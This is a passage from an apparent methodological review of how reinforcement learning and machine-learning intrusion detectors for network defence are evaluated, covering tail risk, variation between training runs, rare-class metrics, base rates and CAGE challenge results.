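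Small tails also make the intervals too narrow. *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall* (2018) tested bootstrap intervals for CVaR on simulated financial data. With 500 observations, they contained the true value 15 to 20 percentage points less often than they should have. The paper cites Gao and Song's explanation that the effective sample size is the number of observations times the tail share. By that measure, CVaR at 5% is estimated from 25 observations in a sample of 500 and from five in a test of 100 episodes. A tester who wants 100 episodes in the worst 5% has to run 2,000.

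Some methods offer stronger guarantees, but their bounds can be too loose to use. GS and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on mean return that assumes only that returns stay within a known range. For one simulated robot with a mean return of 21.7 over 10,000 episodes, the bound was −278.

### Why more episodes cannot replace more training runs

The calculations so far concern one trained controller. They suit an organisation that has already chosen its controller and should test it for as many episodes as it can. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another needs several training runs of each. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that when the subject is variation between runs, the independent units are the training seeds, not the test episodes or successive checkpoints of one run.

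*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives the mathematics. With m runs and N test episodes for each, a simplified version of its formula for the variance of the overall mean is

σ²(run)/m + σ²(episode)/(mN)

where σ(run) is the standard deviation between controllers and σ(episode) the standard deviation between one controller's episodes. More episodes shrink only the second term. Suppose that a researcher trains five controllers and tests each for 1,000 episodes, and that the standard deviation is 20 points between controllers and 40 between episodes. The standard error of the mean is then √(400/5 + 1,600/5,000), or about 9 points. Treating all 5,000 episodes as independent gives √(2,000/5,000), or about 0.6, which is roughly 14 times too small. Testing each controller for a million episodes would still leave an error of about 9 points.

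The paper's remedy is a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws runs at random and then draws episodes within each chosen run. Chan and colleagues also resample whole runs when they calculate CVaR across runs. They found that the algorithms with the best median performance on robot-control tasks and Atari games were not always the most reliable, so ranking methods by their typical run can favour a method with worse failures.

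Bad training runs can be as easy to miss as bad episodes. Patterson and colleagues trained the DQN algorithm many times on a simple navigation task and found that about 5% of runs did very badly. At that rate, a sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including no bad ones. In their example, all ten runs went well, and four of the methods they tried for calculating a confidence interval gave optimistic intervals that missed the true mean. About 20 runs were enough to reflect the variation between runs, and about 30 were enough to estimate the mean accurately.

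*CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, also shows that results from a few seeds can be unreliable. It reports 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On average, the confidence interval was about four times as wide with two seeds as with five, and adding seeds beyond five narrowed it more slowly. But on two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

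The exact version of the rule of three also applies to training runs. If none of five runs produces a dangerous controller, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs that would is 45%. With no dangerous controllers in 20 runs, the limit is 14%, and with none in 50, it is 6%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses a two-sided interval and reports an upper limit of 7.1% for an outcome that occurred in none of its 50 runs.

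Because training takes a lot of computation, some researchers instead report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of runs and averages the rest. This average stabilizes with fewer runs, but Patterson and colleagues object that it can discard the failures that matter. Some of their DQN controllers learned to jump off a simulated cliff at the start of every episode. They consider the interquartile mean more useful for averaging across different tasks, some of which are trivial and some nearly impossible. To describe individual runs, they suggest a tolerance interval, a range that should contain the performance of a stated share of the controllers a method would produce. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, it does not shrink to zero width as the number of runs grows. The simplest one-sided version uses the worst run as its lower limit. With 59 runs, a researcher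 can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future controllers would do no worse than the worst one so far.

### A survey of 66 security studies

Much of the published research falls short of these standards. McFadden and colleagues reviewed studies of deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) in security. They searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar in 2025 and found 1,603 distinct papers. They kept only papers that appeared at a highly ranked venue or came from a reputable publisher and averaged more than ten citations a year, which left 363. Screening for topic, language and length reduced these to 66, published between 2018 and 2025. Fifteen cover intrusion detection, seven cover autonomous network defence, and the rest cover tasks such as disguising malware and finding software flaws.

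Two reviewers independently rated each paper for 11 methodological problems, marking each problem as present, partly present or absent. They agreed on 81.5% of the ratings. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.712, a level usually described as substantial. They settled their disagreements by discussion and chose the milder rating when the evidence was unclear, so the survey is more likely to understate the problems than to overstate them.

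One of the 11 problems was failing to examine how results vary between training runs. Thirty-eight papers (58%) did not discuss multiple runs or variance, 6 (9%) did so partly and 22 (33%) did so adequately. The two reviewers' initial agreement on this problem was 89%, higher than on most of the others. In addition, 71% of papers did not fully show that training had settled on a stable policy before it stopped, which makes it harder to tell whether a bad result comes from the method or an unfinished run.

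These figures do not show how many studies measured tail performance. A paper could pass the variance check by reporting several runs and a standard deviation, yet not reveal that the controller failed badly in one episode out of 20. The survey publishes only totals, so the rate among the seven network-defence papers is unknown. It excludes multi-agent systems, which rules out the team defenders built for CAGE Challenge 4. Because it selects prominent papers, its percentages may not hold for the rest of the field.

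McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and preferably 20 or 50 for stronger claims. They also advise reporting confidence intervals, the interquartile range and risk measures such as CVaR, both during training and for the final controllers. In network defence, Bates and colleagues measure the interquartile range across training runs and CVaR across repeated tests of each trained controller. Five runs is a realistic minimum because training takes so much computation, and many papers in the wider field use no more. But five is far too few to support a claim about rare bad runs, because even if none of the five is bad, the upper limit on the rate of bad runs is still 45%.

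### The MiniCAGE experiments

To illustrate variation between runs, McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE, a simulator that reproduces and extends the second CAGE challenge. A single controller protects a network of 13 machines, including a critical server. It loses 0.1 points for each compromised user machine, 1 for each compromised enterprise machine, 1 for each Restore and 10 each time the attacker disrupts the critical server, so the best possible score is zero.

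They trained controllers with PPO, a standard training algorithm, using its default settings and three variations that each changed one setting: the learning rate, the discount factor γ or a limit on how far the policy can move in one update. They trained 20 controllers with each of the four versions for 2.5 million steps. The default version and the one with a different update limit levelled off after about 2 million steps and varied little between runs. The other two were still improving at the end and varied more. After 500,000 steps, the version with a different learning rate would have looked second best if judged only by the upper end of its confidence interval, but its mean was lower.

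The experiment is good evidence that a single run can be misleading and that small changes in settings matter. It is less informative about the worst controllers, because the published plot shows only means and 95% confidence intervals, not the worst run or the CVaR that the survey recommends. With 20 runs, a confidence interval for the mean is much narrower than the range of the individual controllers' scores, so some controllers probably scored well below the shaded band.

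Further MiniCAGE tests changed the conditions after training. A defender trained to act before the attacker in each step scored −17.2 on average in that order and −72.7 when the attacker acted first. The tests also compared two scripted attackers, B-line, which heads straight for the critical server, and Meander, which tries to take over the whole network on the way. The mean scores were as follows.

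| Attacker in training | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against a mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mix of both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

In the mixed test, the defender trained against B-line alone does almost as well as the one trained against both attackers, and the confidence intervals for all three defenders overlap. But against an attacker who can choose between the two strategies, the defender trained against B-line would score −104.1, about 25 points worse than either of the others. Although the defender trained against Meander has the lowest average in the mixed test, its worst score, −79.0, is practically the same as that of the defender trained against both.

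## Evidence from labelled network traffic

Most published results on learned detectors come from recorded traffic. Researchers attack a laboratory network on a known schedule and condense the recording into flows, each summarising one connection by features such as its duration, packet sizes and timing. They label each flow as benign or as a particular kind of attack, train a detector on some of the flows and test it on the rest. Two public datasets supply most of the results below. CIC-IDS2017 covers five days of traffic. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 covers ten days, during which 50 machines attack an organisation with 420 client machines and 30 servers, according to Parkar, Pandey and colleagues (2026) in *ST-GAT*.

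### What each measure counts

Suppose the ten rare-attack records in the earlier test set of 10,000 come from an infiltration, in which an intruder works from a compromised machine inside the network. Another 990 records come from a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server, and 9,000 are benign. A detector labels all ten infiltration records as benign and gets everything else right.

| Measure | Calculation | Score here | What it can hide |
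|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct labels / all records | 99.9% | Any failure on a small class |
| Recall | Detected attacks / all attacks | 99.0% | False alarms, and rare attacks pooled with common ones |
| False-positive rate | Benign records flagged / all benign records | 0% | Missed attacks |
| Macro F1 | Mean of the F1 scores of all classes | 0.67 | Which class fails, and any class left out of the test |
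| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | Correlation between labels and truth | 0.994 | Rare attacks pooled with common ones |

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, regardless of size. In the example, the F1 scores are about 1 for benign traffic, 1 for the flood and 0 for infiltration. Macro F1 is the only measure in the table that falls sharply when the detector misses infiltration, but it would be about the same for a detector that did moderately badly on all three classes. It would also rise to about 1 if the researcher dropped infiltration from the test.

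For two classes, the MCC is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and FN count the attacks that the detector catches and misses, and TN and FP count the benign records that it passes and flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that labels everything benign scores 0 by convention. Thiyagarajan and Williams (2025), in *Evaluating MCC for Low-Frequency Cyberattack Detection in Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Data*, tested many standard classifiers on 36 infiltration flows and 20,000 benign ones. Several had an accuracy of about 99.8% and an MCC of 0 because they caught no attacks at all. Another caught all 36, with an accuracy of 99.995% and an MCC of 0.986. The two kinds of classifier are less than 0.2 percentage points apart in accuracy and almost the whole scale apart in MCC. But this works because infiltration was the only attack in the test. In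 the example above, the flood records keep the MCC close to 1.

### Base rates

Precision, F1 and MCC all depend on how common attacks are in the test set. Suppose a detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If 2,000 of 10,000 test flows are malicious, it raises 1,980 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so its precision is 96%.

Suppose an organisation installs this controller on a network with a million flows a day, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99 of these and also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign flows, or 9,999. Only about 1% of its alerts are now real, and its MCC has fallen from 0.97 to 0.10, although its recall and false-positive rate have not changed. For half of its alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. If each alert triggered a block, the controller would block nearly 10,000 benign flows a day.

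The share of benign traffic varies widely between benchmarks. *BARS* (2026) gives it as 82% for CIC-IDS2017, while attacks make up most of CICDDoS2019, another popular dataset. In *A Calibrated and Explainable Bimodal Machine Learning Framework for Hybrid Intrusion Detection* (2026), Aslam, Li and colleagues trained a detector without examples of cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack that plants malicious code in web pages, and then tested whether it would flag XSS as abnormal. It caught 78% of XSS flows at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the area under its precision–recall curve, roughly its average precision across all alert thresholds, was only 0.05. If XSS makes up 0.06% of traffic, the share they give for the dataset, about one in 22 alerts at the 1% false-positive rate would be correct.

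### Rare attacks behind a high accuracy

Luna, Niure Kandel and colleagues (2025), in *Dueling Deep Q-Learning for Intrusion Detection*, trained a detector with deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network estimates the return from each possible action. Each action is a label, and the detector gains reward for a correct label, loses reward for a wrong one, and gets a bonus for a streak of correct labels. They report an average accuracy of 99.68% on 2,177,804 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

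Their results table also lists 173 flows from web attacks, with a recall of zero. They say they excluded this class from the analysis because it was so small. They considered giving web attacks more weight in the reward or generating artificial examples, but worried that a detector might learn quirks of the artificial data.

The 173 flows are 0.008% of the total, so detecting all or none of them would barely change accuracy. Macro F1 would change a great deal, since the published F1 scores average 0.996 over the other five classes and 0.83 over all six. Labelling every flow benign would give an accuracy of 88.9%. The reported accuracy of 99.68% must be some other kind of average, because the recalls in the table imply 99.96%. The table covers exactly as many flows as the whole study used, which suggests that the test included training traffic. If so, the detector missed even web attacks that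 it had trained on.

Classifiers with high accuracy can also differ widely in rare-class performance. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, compared ways of combining several classifiers on 100,000 flows from CIC-IDS2017, repeating the experiment with ten random seeds. The table shows the best single classifier and three of the combinations.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Rare-class recall |
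|---|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.752 |
| Weighted by accuracy on each sample | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.684 |
| Majority vote | 0.995 | 0.783 | 0.589 |
| Weighted by contribution to the group (VCG) | 0.995 | 0.765 | 0.563 |

Wang had proposed VCG for other settings and presents this as a negative result. One explanation in the paper is that averaging dilutes the signal when only one classifier recognises a rare attack.

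VCG's recall on some rare classes was far below its published rare-class average of 0.563. It caught 95% of password-guessing attacks but only 27% of web attacks and 4% of bot traffic. These three recalls average 0.42. The average rises to the published figure if port scans, which VCG caught 99% of the time, count as a fourth rare class. Results for web attacks varied greatly between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.31 and a mean of 0.27. An organisation that trained this detector once could therefore get one that caught most web attacks or almost none.

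### Correcting for rare classes

Rare-class failures are not inevitable. One remedy is class weighting, which makes errors on rare classes count for more in training. If a training set has N examples in C classes, and N_c of them belong to class c, each error on that class gets the weight

w_c = N / (C × N_c)

Parkar and colleagues used these weights to train a neural network that labels windows of 20 consecutive flows. An error on the rarest attack, a slow denial-of-service attack called Slowloris, counted about 456 times as much as an error on benign traffic. Macro F1 averaged 0.967 over three seeds. Resampling, which shows the network rare examples more often and benign ones less often, gave 0.944 and lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.0%. Every version of the network used some correction for rarity, so the comparison doesn't show how much better weighting is than no correction.

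In the best run with weighting, the model caught 33 of 36 infiltration windows but also labelled 11 of the 1,367 benign windows as infiltration, a ratio of three real alerts to each false one. If only one window in 10,000 contained an infiltration, the same rates would produce about 88 false alarms for each real one.

Some of the best scores are based on very few examples. The same run scored a perfect F1 on Slowloris and on another denial-of-service attack, GoldenEye, but the test contained only three Slowloris windows and nine GoldenEye windows. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the 95% lower limits on recall are 37% for Slowloris and 72% for GoldenEye. Parkar and colleagues advise caution about these scores. They had also removed four classes that were too small to split between training and testing, including all three kinds of web attack, so macro F1 excludes those classes.

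Aslam and colleagues combined resampling with a lower alert threshold for XSS. Lowering the threshold raised recall from 0.40 to 0.64. With the final F1 of 0.51, this implies a precision of about 0.42, so more than half of the flows labelled XSS were something else. Using a separate detector for each kind of attack can also raise recall, with a similar increase in false alarms. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, raised recall on distributed floods from 0.2% to 68.4% this way, but only half of the alerts were correct. Whether the higher recall justifies the extra false alarms depends on whether an alert goes to an analyst or triggers an action.

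### Testing on attacks the detector has not seen

Campos also found a more basic problem with the usual practice of splitting flows at random into training and test sets. A single attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, so the test set contains near-copies of training flows, and the detector can score well by recognising them. On CIC-IDS2017, a random split gave an F1 of 0.997 for telling attacks from benign traffic. When Campos held out whole attacks, using days as approximate boundaries where the data did not mark them, the best F1 fell to 0.596. Recall was 0.474, so the detector missed more than half of the attack flows. When it also had to name the kind of attack, it labelled none of the infiltration flows correctly.

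This demanding test may exaggerate the detectors' weakness, partly because some held-out attacks used tools that did not appear in training. Errors in the dataset also matter, since the best F1 rose to 0.949 on a corrected version of the same traffic. In addition, an analyst may need only a few correct alerts to notice an intrusion, even if the detector misses most of the attack's flows. However, real attackers do change tools, and detectors transferred poorly even between similar laboratories. One detector trained on CIC-IDS2017 caught only 23.5% of attack flows in the 2018 dataset, although 99.6% of its alerts were correct.

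Holding out attacks also shows how little independent evidence these large datasets contain. CIC-IDS2017 has 13,832 flows from the password-guessing tool Patator, but they come from just two attacks. A confidence interval that treated each flow as independent would be far too narrow.

### Alert triage

After detection, an analyst or program decides whether an alert is real, a step called triage. Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026), in *I2C-GRPO*, trained a small language model to investigate alerts by asking questions, such as which other hosts a suspicious machine has contacted. Other programs retrieve the evidence and review the verdict. During training, the model earned reward when its questions targeted findings on a ranked checklist that stronger models had prepared. The researchers trained the model three times and tested it on five sets of alerts.

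| Test set | Malicious alerts | Mean F1 (standard deviation) | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA 2000, multi-stage attacks | 30 | 0.896 (0.009) | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, floods | 400 | 0.869 (0.022) | 86.3% | 3.2% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, botnet | 250 | 0.862 (0.007) | 82.4% | 2.2% |
| CICDDoS2019, floods | 400 | 0.854 (0.019) | 84.7% | 3.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, infiltration | 200 | 0.731 (0.011) | 65.5% | 3.4% |

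The average F1 over the five sets is 0.84, but on infiltration the model misses about a third of malicious alerts. The gap between infiltration and the next-worst set is 0.12, several times the standard deviation between training runs, so an unlucky run is unlikely to explain it. The full investigation did improve this worst case, as F1 on infiltration was only 0.515 when the model had to decide immediately from the initial evidence.

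The three runs give much weaker evidence about the training method itself. The main comparison was with a version whose reward weighted every checklist item equally. The ranked version did better on all five sets, by 3.1 to 5.8 points of F1. On the 2018 floods, where its lead was largest, the 95% interval ran from about 0.1 to 11.5 points. As Zloof and colleagues point out, these intervals describe variation between training runs on fixed alerts, not between attack campaigns.

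They also warn that 20% of the alerts in each set are malicious, whereas the share can be much smaller in practice. The model's precision on the 2018 floods was 88%, but at the same recall and false-positive rate it would be about 22% if only 1% of alerts were malicious.

### Detectors trained across several sites

In federated learning, several sites train a shared detector without pooling their traffic. Each site trains a model on its own data, and a server combines the models. The combined model can perform well on average but poorly at one site, much as a team of controllers can have one weak agent.

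The mean was a fair summary in *BRFID* (2026), which reports accuracy for each site on CIC-IDS2017. The lowest figure was 0.9989 and the mean was 0.9992. In a further test, one site sabotaged the training by giving some of its traffic false labels. When 60% of its labels were false, the accuracy of its own model fell to 0.8433, while the accuracy of the combined detector changed by at most 0.02 percentage points. The worst result came from the attacking site, so the test shows that the combined detector resisted the attack. It also shows that overall accuracy can stay stable when a participant is compromised.

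Jameel, Ghosh and El Gamal (2025), in *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System*, divided CIC-IDS2017 among 11 sites, each with a different kind of attack. They measured accuracy as the average of recall on attacks and recall on benign traffic, so that common benign flows would not dominate the score. The mean over the sites was 74.27% with ordinary federated training and 98.18% with resampling. They warn that averaging models can reduce performance at some sites, but their summary table gives only the mean over sites. With a mean of 98.18%, one site could score 80% if the other ten were perfect, for example by raising no false alarms but missing 40% of its attacks.

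In tests reported by *EdgeDetect* (2026), overall accuracy fell from 98.0% to 94.2% as traffic became less alike across sites, with the largest losses on attacks that were rare or easily confused with others. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a collapse in fairness between common and rare attacks even when the sites had similar traffic. It measures fairness with Jain's index, which is (Σx)² / (nΣx²) for n scores x and equals 1 when all scores are the same. The index would still be 0.9 if a detector caught every attack in nine classes and none in the tenth, so the lowest score should be reported beside it.

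### What a recording leaves out

In recorded traffic, the next flow is the same whatever the detector does. Luna and colleagues present flows to their detector in chronological order, as a reinforcement learning environment would, but when the detector mislabels a flow, only the reward changes. On a live network, blocking a connection might stop an intruder, cut off a customer or make an application retry and create more traffic. Campos suggests linking detectors to countermeasures, such as limiting traffic when a detector reports a distributed flood. Only half of the separate flood detector's alerts were correct, but nobody can tell from the recording how many users would have lost service, or for how long.

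The attacker in recorded traffic cannot respond to the defender either. A live attacker whose flood is blocked may slow down, switch tools or move to another machine, and one who knows that a detector misses web attacks can start with those. Zloof and colleagues explicitly exclude live response and tampering with the monitoring system from their study. Testing a response policy requires an environment that changes with the defender's actions, and testing it against an adaptive opponent also requires an attacker that can change its behaviour.

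## Evidence from repeated simulation of network defence

Researchers can rerun a simulator thousands of times with one condition changed. The 20-run MiniCAGE experiment varied the training algorithm's settings, while *Beyond Rewards* (Bates et al., ICML 2026) varied the reward.

### Five rewards in two simulators

Most network-defence simulators use a dense reward, which gives points or penalties for many conditions at almost every step. A sparse reward is zero except in one or two stated conditions. Bates and colleagues compared five reward functions in Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator, and four in MiniCAGE.

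| Reward | Yawning Titan, at each step | MiniCAGE, at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user zone |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the critical server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine | Not tested |
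| Complex dense negative | As dense negative, plus penalties for the defender's actions | The simulator's default reward |

In the Yawning Titan simulator, 2 to 50 machines form a chain, and the attacker enters at a fixed point and spreads. It attacks on 90% of steps and always succeeds. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or, in the extended version, place a decoy. The attacker moves first in some tests and the defender in others. In a third group the order alternates, so the attacker sometimes moves twice before the defender can respond. For each combination of settings, Bates and colleagues trained 25 controllers and tested the final ones for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The whole project took about 1,478 processor-days, which helps to explain why few studies repeat training in this way.

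Returns from different rewards are not comparable, so the study scores every controller by the number of compromised machines at each step t:

score(t) = max(number partway through the step, number at the end of the step)

They call this the ground-truth score, and lower is better. When the attacker moves first, the best possible defender restores each machine immediately after the attacker takes it, so the network is clean at the end of every step. This defender earns the full 100 points per episode under the sparse positive reward, but its ground-truth score is 0.9 because the attacker has broken in on 90% of steps. A defender that moves first and places decoys can reach a score of zero.

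The main results below are for controllers trained with PPO. The Yawning Titan figures are for the extended version, averaged over all network sizes and orders of play.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, mean | Yawning Titan, CVaR at 5% | MiniCAGE, mean | MiniCAGE, CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
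| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the two rewards with a positive part did much better than the dense ones on both measures. This was also true on average with DQN, but not in every setting. When the defender moved first, DQN controllers trained with the dense negative reward averaged 0.77 compromised machines with a CVaR of 0.96, compared with 2.12 and 4.52 for those trained with the sparse positive reward.

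### Failed runs inside the averages

Some controllers in Yawning Titan did badly, even though each CVaR is at most 8% above the mean. On the 50-machine network with the defender moving first, 23 of the 25 controllers trained with the sparse positive reward reached the perfect score of zero, and the mean over all 25 was 1.36 compromised machines. The other two must therefore have averaged about 17 (25 × 1.36 / 2). With the sparse positive-negative reward, 24 controllers were perfect and the mean was 0.81, so the remaining one lost about 20 machines, two-fifths of the network.

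The published CVaR for sparse positive in this order of play, averaged over network sizes, is 0.28, barely above the mean of 0.27. A CVaR across the 25 runs on the largest network would have been at least 17. The study evidently takes the worst episodes of each controller and then averages over controllers, which combines the two failures with the 23 successes.

Averaging over the order of play has a similar effect. With 50 machines and the alternating order, sparse positive-negative controllers averaged 18.0 compromised machines, although the best of them averaged 0.94. The CVaR reported for this reward and network size is 7.17, less than half the 18.0 average, because it also includes the two easier orders.

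Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards make training more reliable. Within a run, performance changed much more smoothly under sparse rewards, although the printed definition of this measure doesn't correct for the rewards' different scales. The results for disagreement between runs are mixed. In Yawning Titan, disagreement was 0.12 with sparse positive rewards and 0.31 with complex dense negative rewards, but in MiniCAGE it was 0.46 and 0.31. This measure is also hard to interpret because it divides each result by the spread between runs before calculating the interquartile range, so doubling every gap between runs would leave it unchanged.

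The counts of perfect controllers are more informative. On 50 machines with the attacker moving first, all 25 controllers trained with each of the two better sparse rewards reached the best possible score, and none trained with the other three rewards did. The difference is large, but with 25 successes in 25 runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 11%.

### A better mean with a worse tail

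In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive reward had the best mean but a CVaR about 50% higher than that of the default reward. With DQN, the sparse positive reward again had a better mean than the default (1.48 versus 1.57) but a higher CVaR (2.97 versus 2.32). These results are an exception to the study's general conclusion that sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies.

When scored by the default reward, sparse positive controllers had a better median per step than the default ones (−0.97 against −1.09) but a worse mean (−1.37 against −0.99). Bates and colleagues attribute the worse tail to a higher chance that the attacker disrupts the critical server. These disruptions averaged 0.28 per episode with the sparse positive reward and 0.03 with the default. At the published rate, and at 10 points each, they would account for less than 0.03 of the 0.38-point difference in means, so they cannot be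 the whole explanation.

Which controller is safer depends on which machines matter most. The ground-truth score weights a laptop and the critical server equally. Sparse positive controllers mostly confined the attacker to user machines. Under them, the attacker gained privileged access to enterprise machines 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 under the default reward. Yet the default controllers lost the critical server's service about a ninth as often. Bates and colleagues suggest that more tuning might fix the sparse controllers' weakness. They also consider that the best way to protect the server may be to sacrifice enterprise machines and keep the attacker stuck near its target, but they call this untenable in practice. It might still be acceptable to a factory operator who would have to stop production if the server failed.

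### When sparse rewards work

A dense reward can lead a controller to learn the wrong trade-off. In MiniCAGE, the default penalty for one Restore equals the penalty for leaving a user machine compromised for ten steps. This discourages the defender from cleaning user machines, even though the attacker has to pass through them to reach the server. Controllers trained with the default reward used 57 Restores per episode on enterprise machines and 16 on user machines. Those trained with the sparse positive reward used 3 on enterprise machines and 63 on user machines. They also used fewer Restores in total (66 against 86), even though their reward did not penalise restoring.

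This explanation does not cover the dense negative reward in Yawning Titan, which penalises only compromised machines. When a defender can end every step with a clean network, doing so earns the highest possible return under both the dense negative and sparse positive rewards. The worse results of controllers trained with the dense negative reward in that case must come from the learning process. Bates and colleagues used untuned default settings, so tuning might close some of the gap.

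Their recommendation applies only if the reward matches the defender's goal and the controller encounters it often enough during training. The sparse positive reward meets the second condition because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network. The sparse negative reward does not, because a defender sees total compromise less often as it improves and so has little left to learn from. In a further test on ten machines, subtracting one point from every sparse positive reward made little difference, so the advantage does not depend on the reward being a positive number.

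Leaving out action penalties has its own risk. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, the sparse positive controllers restored a machine at all 100 steps. This is optimal under the ground-truth score, but it might not be optimal for the people using those machines.

### Rule-based and learned teams in CAGE Challenge 4

In the public competition for CAGE Challenge 4, teams using hand-written rules took the first four places. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes KEEP, the best learned entry, which finished fifth. Its five agents represent the network as a graph, so they can handle a changing number of machines. King and colleagues report that the organisers blamed the other learned teams' results mainly on their inability to handle this change. The security company PUNCH Cyber, which also competed,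 found in *PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions* that a simple rule did much better than its own learned agents. Under that rule, each agent analysed the machines in its zone in turn and restored the infected ones.

KEEP scored −193.68 on the leaderboard. The developers of H-MARL Expert, another learned team, report a mean of −129.53 over 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of 44.60 between episodes. Rice and colleagues, who cite this result, reran both teams and obtained similar means. The standard error of H-MARL Expert's mean is about 4.5 points (44.60/√100), so its lead over KEEP is much larger than chance variation between episodes would explain.

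If H-MARL's returns were normally distributed, the worst 5% would average about −222, but returns in this simulator may be far from normal. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on each of the same 100 scenarios, changing only the random numbers it used to choose actions. These choices and their consequences accounted for 88.9% of the variance between episodes. The standard deviation between replays was 36.5 points in the median scenario and 335.4 in the most variable one, so KEEP could do well or terribly on the same network depending on its random choices. When KEEP instead always took its most probable action, its mean return fell from −187 to −552.

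Results also varied between training runs, so KEEP's published score describes only one trained team. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training program and retrained KEEP with three seeds. The mean scores ranged from −316.72 to −189.97, a gap about twice the difference between KEEP and H-MARL.

The mean also combines different kinds of loss. The one-point penalty for each Restore made up 41.4% of KEEP's loss in the tests by Rice and colleagues, and 40 of the 51 points separating the two learned teams on matched scenarios. An organisation that cared only about compromised machines would therefore see a much smaller difference between the teams.

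### Similar totals against different attackers

The attacker in those tests always followed the same script. The second CAGE challenge had used both the direct B-line attacker and the slower Meander. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) tested several learned defenders for 1,000 episodes against each attacker at three episode lengths. The total below is the sum of the six means, and the other columns are for 100-step episodes.

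| Defender | Total | Against B-line | Against Meander | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of ensembles | −57.14 | −11.50 | −19.45 | −19.45 |
| Trained on one attacker at a time | −69.91 | −19.82 | −18.24 | −19.82 |
| Trained on a mix, with a learned representation of actions | −72.26 | −17.72 | −24.31 | −24.31 |
| Single tuned controller | −73.44 | −17.04 | −22.82 | −22.82 |
| Separate policies for action and target | −120.15 | −17.72 | −57.89 | −57.89 |

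The second and third defenders have similar totals but opposite weaknesses. The one trained on a single attacker at a time spent more of its training on Meander, which Wolk and colleagues think explains its strength against that attacker. The worse of its two scores is almost equal to that of the group of ensembles, although its total is about 13 points lower. The last two defenders are nearly equal against B-line and 35 points apart against Meander. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because Wolk and colleagues found that the results varied considerably with the random seed.

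Both attackers were known during training. Wolk and colleagues also tested their defenders against an unfamiliar attacker, and the defenders did worse even though this attacker was less efficient than those used in training. King and colleagues found a more extreme case when they slowed both standard attackers by making them do nothing on half of their turns. The winner of the second challenge tries to identify the attacker and then uses a policy trained against it. In the worst case, its loss rose by 1,982% because it misidentified the slowed Meander as B-line. King and colleagues' own graph-based defender did about as well against the slowed attackers as before, or better.

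The defender in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) classifies an attacker as Meander if it scans two different machines in the first four steps, and never changes that classification. The defender could therefore misclassify an attacker that rests half the time, which will often scan fewer than two machines in those steps. The rule works on the two standard attackers, so a test with only those would not expose the problem.

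### Agents that share a reward

In a team, a good total can also conceal an agent that contributes little. The shared reward in CAGE Challenge 4 is roughly the sum of what happens in each agent's part of the network:

R = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅

Suppose the fifth agent finds an action that saves 2 points per episode in its own zone, while chance events elsewhere make R vary with a standard deviation of 60. The standard error of the mean would take about 900 episodes to shrink to the size of the improvement (60/√900 = 2). Until then, the agent has little evidence that the action helped. If its teammates already defend well, it also receives a good reward for doing nothing, and its early experiments may interfere with their work and lower the team's reward. Training can then settle on a policy in which the agent does very little, which researchers call the lazy-agent problem.

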